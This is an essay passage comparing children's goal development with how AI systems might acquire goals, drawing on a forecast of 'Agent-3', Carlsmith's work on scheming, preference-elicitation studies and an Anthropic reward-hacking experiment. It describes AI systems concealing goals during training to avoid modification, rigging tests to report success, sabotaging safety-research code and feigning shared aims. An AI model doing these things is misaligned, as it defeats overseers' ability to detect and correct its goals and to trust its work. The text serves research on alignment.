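The forecast discusses ideologies separately, among goals that training might not explain at all. Some people who study philosophy develop grand ambitions that nobody rewarded them for, and Agent-3 might also reason its way to such a goal. The forecast's treatment of careers is therefore close to the gradual account, while its treatment of ideologies is closer to the concept-gated account. It uses the human cases as analogies and cites no evidence from studies of children.

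Kokotajlo and two colleagues, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each guessed how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. One person's guesses can add up to more than 100 per cent because a system could have several kinds of goal.

| Agent-3's goals | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written instructions say | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
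| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward itself | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or things useful for most goals, such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Others, including ideologies | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Three people who had worked on the same scenario could differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of how likely a system was to want reward. The human case evidently doesn't settle the question, even for people who take it seriously.

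The forecast also describes how a means might become an end. A system that wants to be helpful learns that gathering information, accumulating resources and flattering people all help. At first it works out each time why they are useful. That reasoning takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, and the system goes on accumulating resources as an end in itself. Mill described the same change in the miser, but he didn't have this mechanism to explain it. The mechanism might also explain why Allport's businessman kept working after he had enough money, if he had stopped asking himself what the work was for.

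Kokotajlo also raises the possibility that reward can change the concept itself, which he had only hinted at in his earlier question about X and X′. A young engineer who thinks the army is unethical may change his mind after a defence company offers him a well-paid job. Another person keeps her ideology but "adds nuance" until it permits whatever her colleagues approve of. Similarly, a system that earns more reward by being slightly misleading might keep the goal of honesty but come to understand honesty more loosely, so that its concept changes as it learns without becoming more accurate.

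### Lying before wages

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* examines when a system might acquire goals that reach beyond the period of training in which its actions earn reward. In one example, developers train a system to collect gold coins, and it comes to want as many as possible over all time. If this happens before the system understands that it is in training, the developers can detect this goal by offering it a choice between some coins now and more coins later, and adjust it if it chooses to wait. If it already understands that it is in training, it may take the coins now so that nobody changes its goal, and the test would miss the goal.

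Children can hide what they want years before they can want a high salary or a different system of government. Most start to lie at two or three but don't understand where wages come from until after ten, and Adelson's interviewees began to reason about society as a whole only at around fifteen. This order is inferred from separate studies of different children. Nobody has followed the same children from when they first lie to when they first take up a political cause.

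If AI systems developed in the same order, developers couldn't count on seeing an abstract goal before the system was able to conceal it. But a three-year-old's lies are much less demanding than the deception Carlsmith has in mind. In Ding's game, the child only has to point briefly to the wrong cup, while a system that hid its love of gold coins would have to act against it throughout training. The ages show that children could hide such goals, but not how often they do, and children tend to announce their ambitions because adults are usually pleased to hear them.

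Carlsmith suggests that long-term goals might also appear when a system reflects on what it wants. It could begin with a mix of habits and impulses that favour gold coins, and only later decide that it wants as many as possible for ever. He loosely compares this to people who think hard about ethics and conclude that they should care about the distant future. But he warns against relying on the comparison, because many people manage other difficult thinking well without ever reflecting in this way, and those who do reflect often still choose short-term goals. He also doubts that a tiny change to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family could make him devote himself to the distant future. If Carlsmith is right, and artificial networks are similar, small steps in training may not easily lead from a modest goal to a vast one.

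### Where children and language models differ

The biggest difference between children and language models is the order in which they learn. A baby wants milk and company long before she has any concept of wealth, and by the time she learns it, her early wants have had years to influence what she does with it. A language model is trained on text about wages, rank and revolution before anyone trains it to pursue anything. On the concept-gated account, it could therefore acquire an abstract goal as soon as that later training begins, without an earlier period of simpler wants that developers could observe. On the gradual account, its goals should still depend on what it was rewarded for first. The mixed account is hard to apply because it is unclear whether a model that has only predicted text has any older motive for the new concepts to redirect.

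The comparison between lying and wages has the same problem. Children learn about the two several years apart, but a model learns about both from the same books at roughly the same time, so the gap may not exist for a model.

Children also have drives that nobody chose for them. Puberty, for example, may strengthen a girl's wish for respect. A language model has no equivalent unless its developers change the training, and they can examine the new rewards that come with that change. Turner and Pope were fairly optimistic because developers decide what to reinforce, which parents mostly can't do. Their critics replied that children learn to cooperate among people who are about as clever as they are and can often tell when a child is lying. An AI system that became cleverer than its overseers would no longer face that check.

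### What models prefer, and what cheating leads to

Researchers have begun to test models directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They then tested whether a single scale of value could account for each model's choices. On their scale, each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

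P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average value of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. Preferences are inconsistent when they form a cycle, as when a model prefers a parrot to a holiday, a holiday to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form cycles. Fewer than 1 per cent did in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

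This evidence that a goal develops gradually has the same weakness as asking six-year-olds to choose between popularity and friendship. A small model that doesn't understand legal ownership can only guess, and its guesses will look like incoherent values. It could become more consistent simply by understanding the options better. The study also compared different models, as the wish surveys compared different children, so the results don't show how any one model changed during training.

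Stating a preference isn't the same as having a goal either, as Damon's dreamers showed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted scales predicted about 94 per cent of the held-back choices. The study also examined behaviour, and its subtitle describes a gap between the models' preferences and what they do. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) varied the setting in which the models were supposedly working. Their overall rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same, but how much of one outcome they would trade for another changed by large factors. A person whose trade-offs changed that much from one workplace to another would seem to have opinions more than goals.

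In November 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published an experiment that comes closer to showing a narrow aim becoming broader. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test report success when the program didn't work. They then trained it on real tasks where such cheating earned reward. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code for safety research and pretending to share its developers' aims. On the gradual account, a small desire for reward should spread in roughly this way.

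However, how far the bad behaviour spread depended on what the cheating meant. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but showed much less of the other bad behaviour, even though the rewards were the same. What the reward meant also seems to have mattered to the preschoolers who drew for a certificate. The model may have connected cheating with a concept, learned from text, of the sort of character who cheats, and become more like that character. Similarly, in earlier work that Kokotajlo cites, models were more inclined to seek reward by cheating if they had read documents claiming that models do this. A concept seems to have influenced how a goal developed, though the reward was still needed to make cheating worthwhile.

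Researchers could study this more closely in models than in children. They can save copies of a model throughout its training and give each copy the same tests, so they don't have to infer individual development from group averages. They could also train two copies of a model with the same rewards, but remove everything about money from one copy's training text. If both copies hoarded tokens in a game, but only the one trained on text about money looked for a bank, the hoarding would have come from the rewards and the search for a bank from the concept of money.
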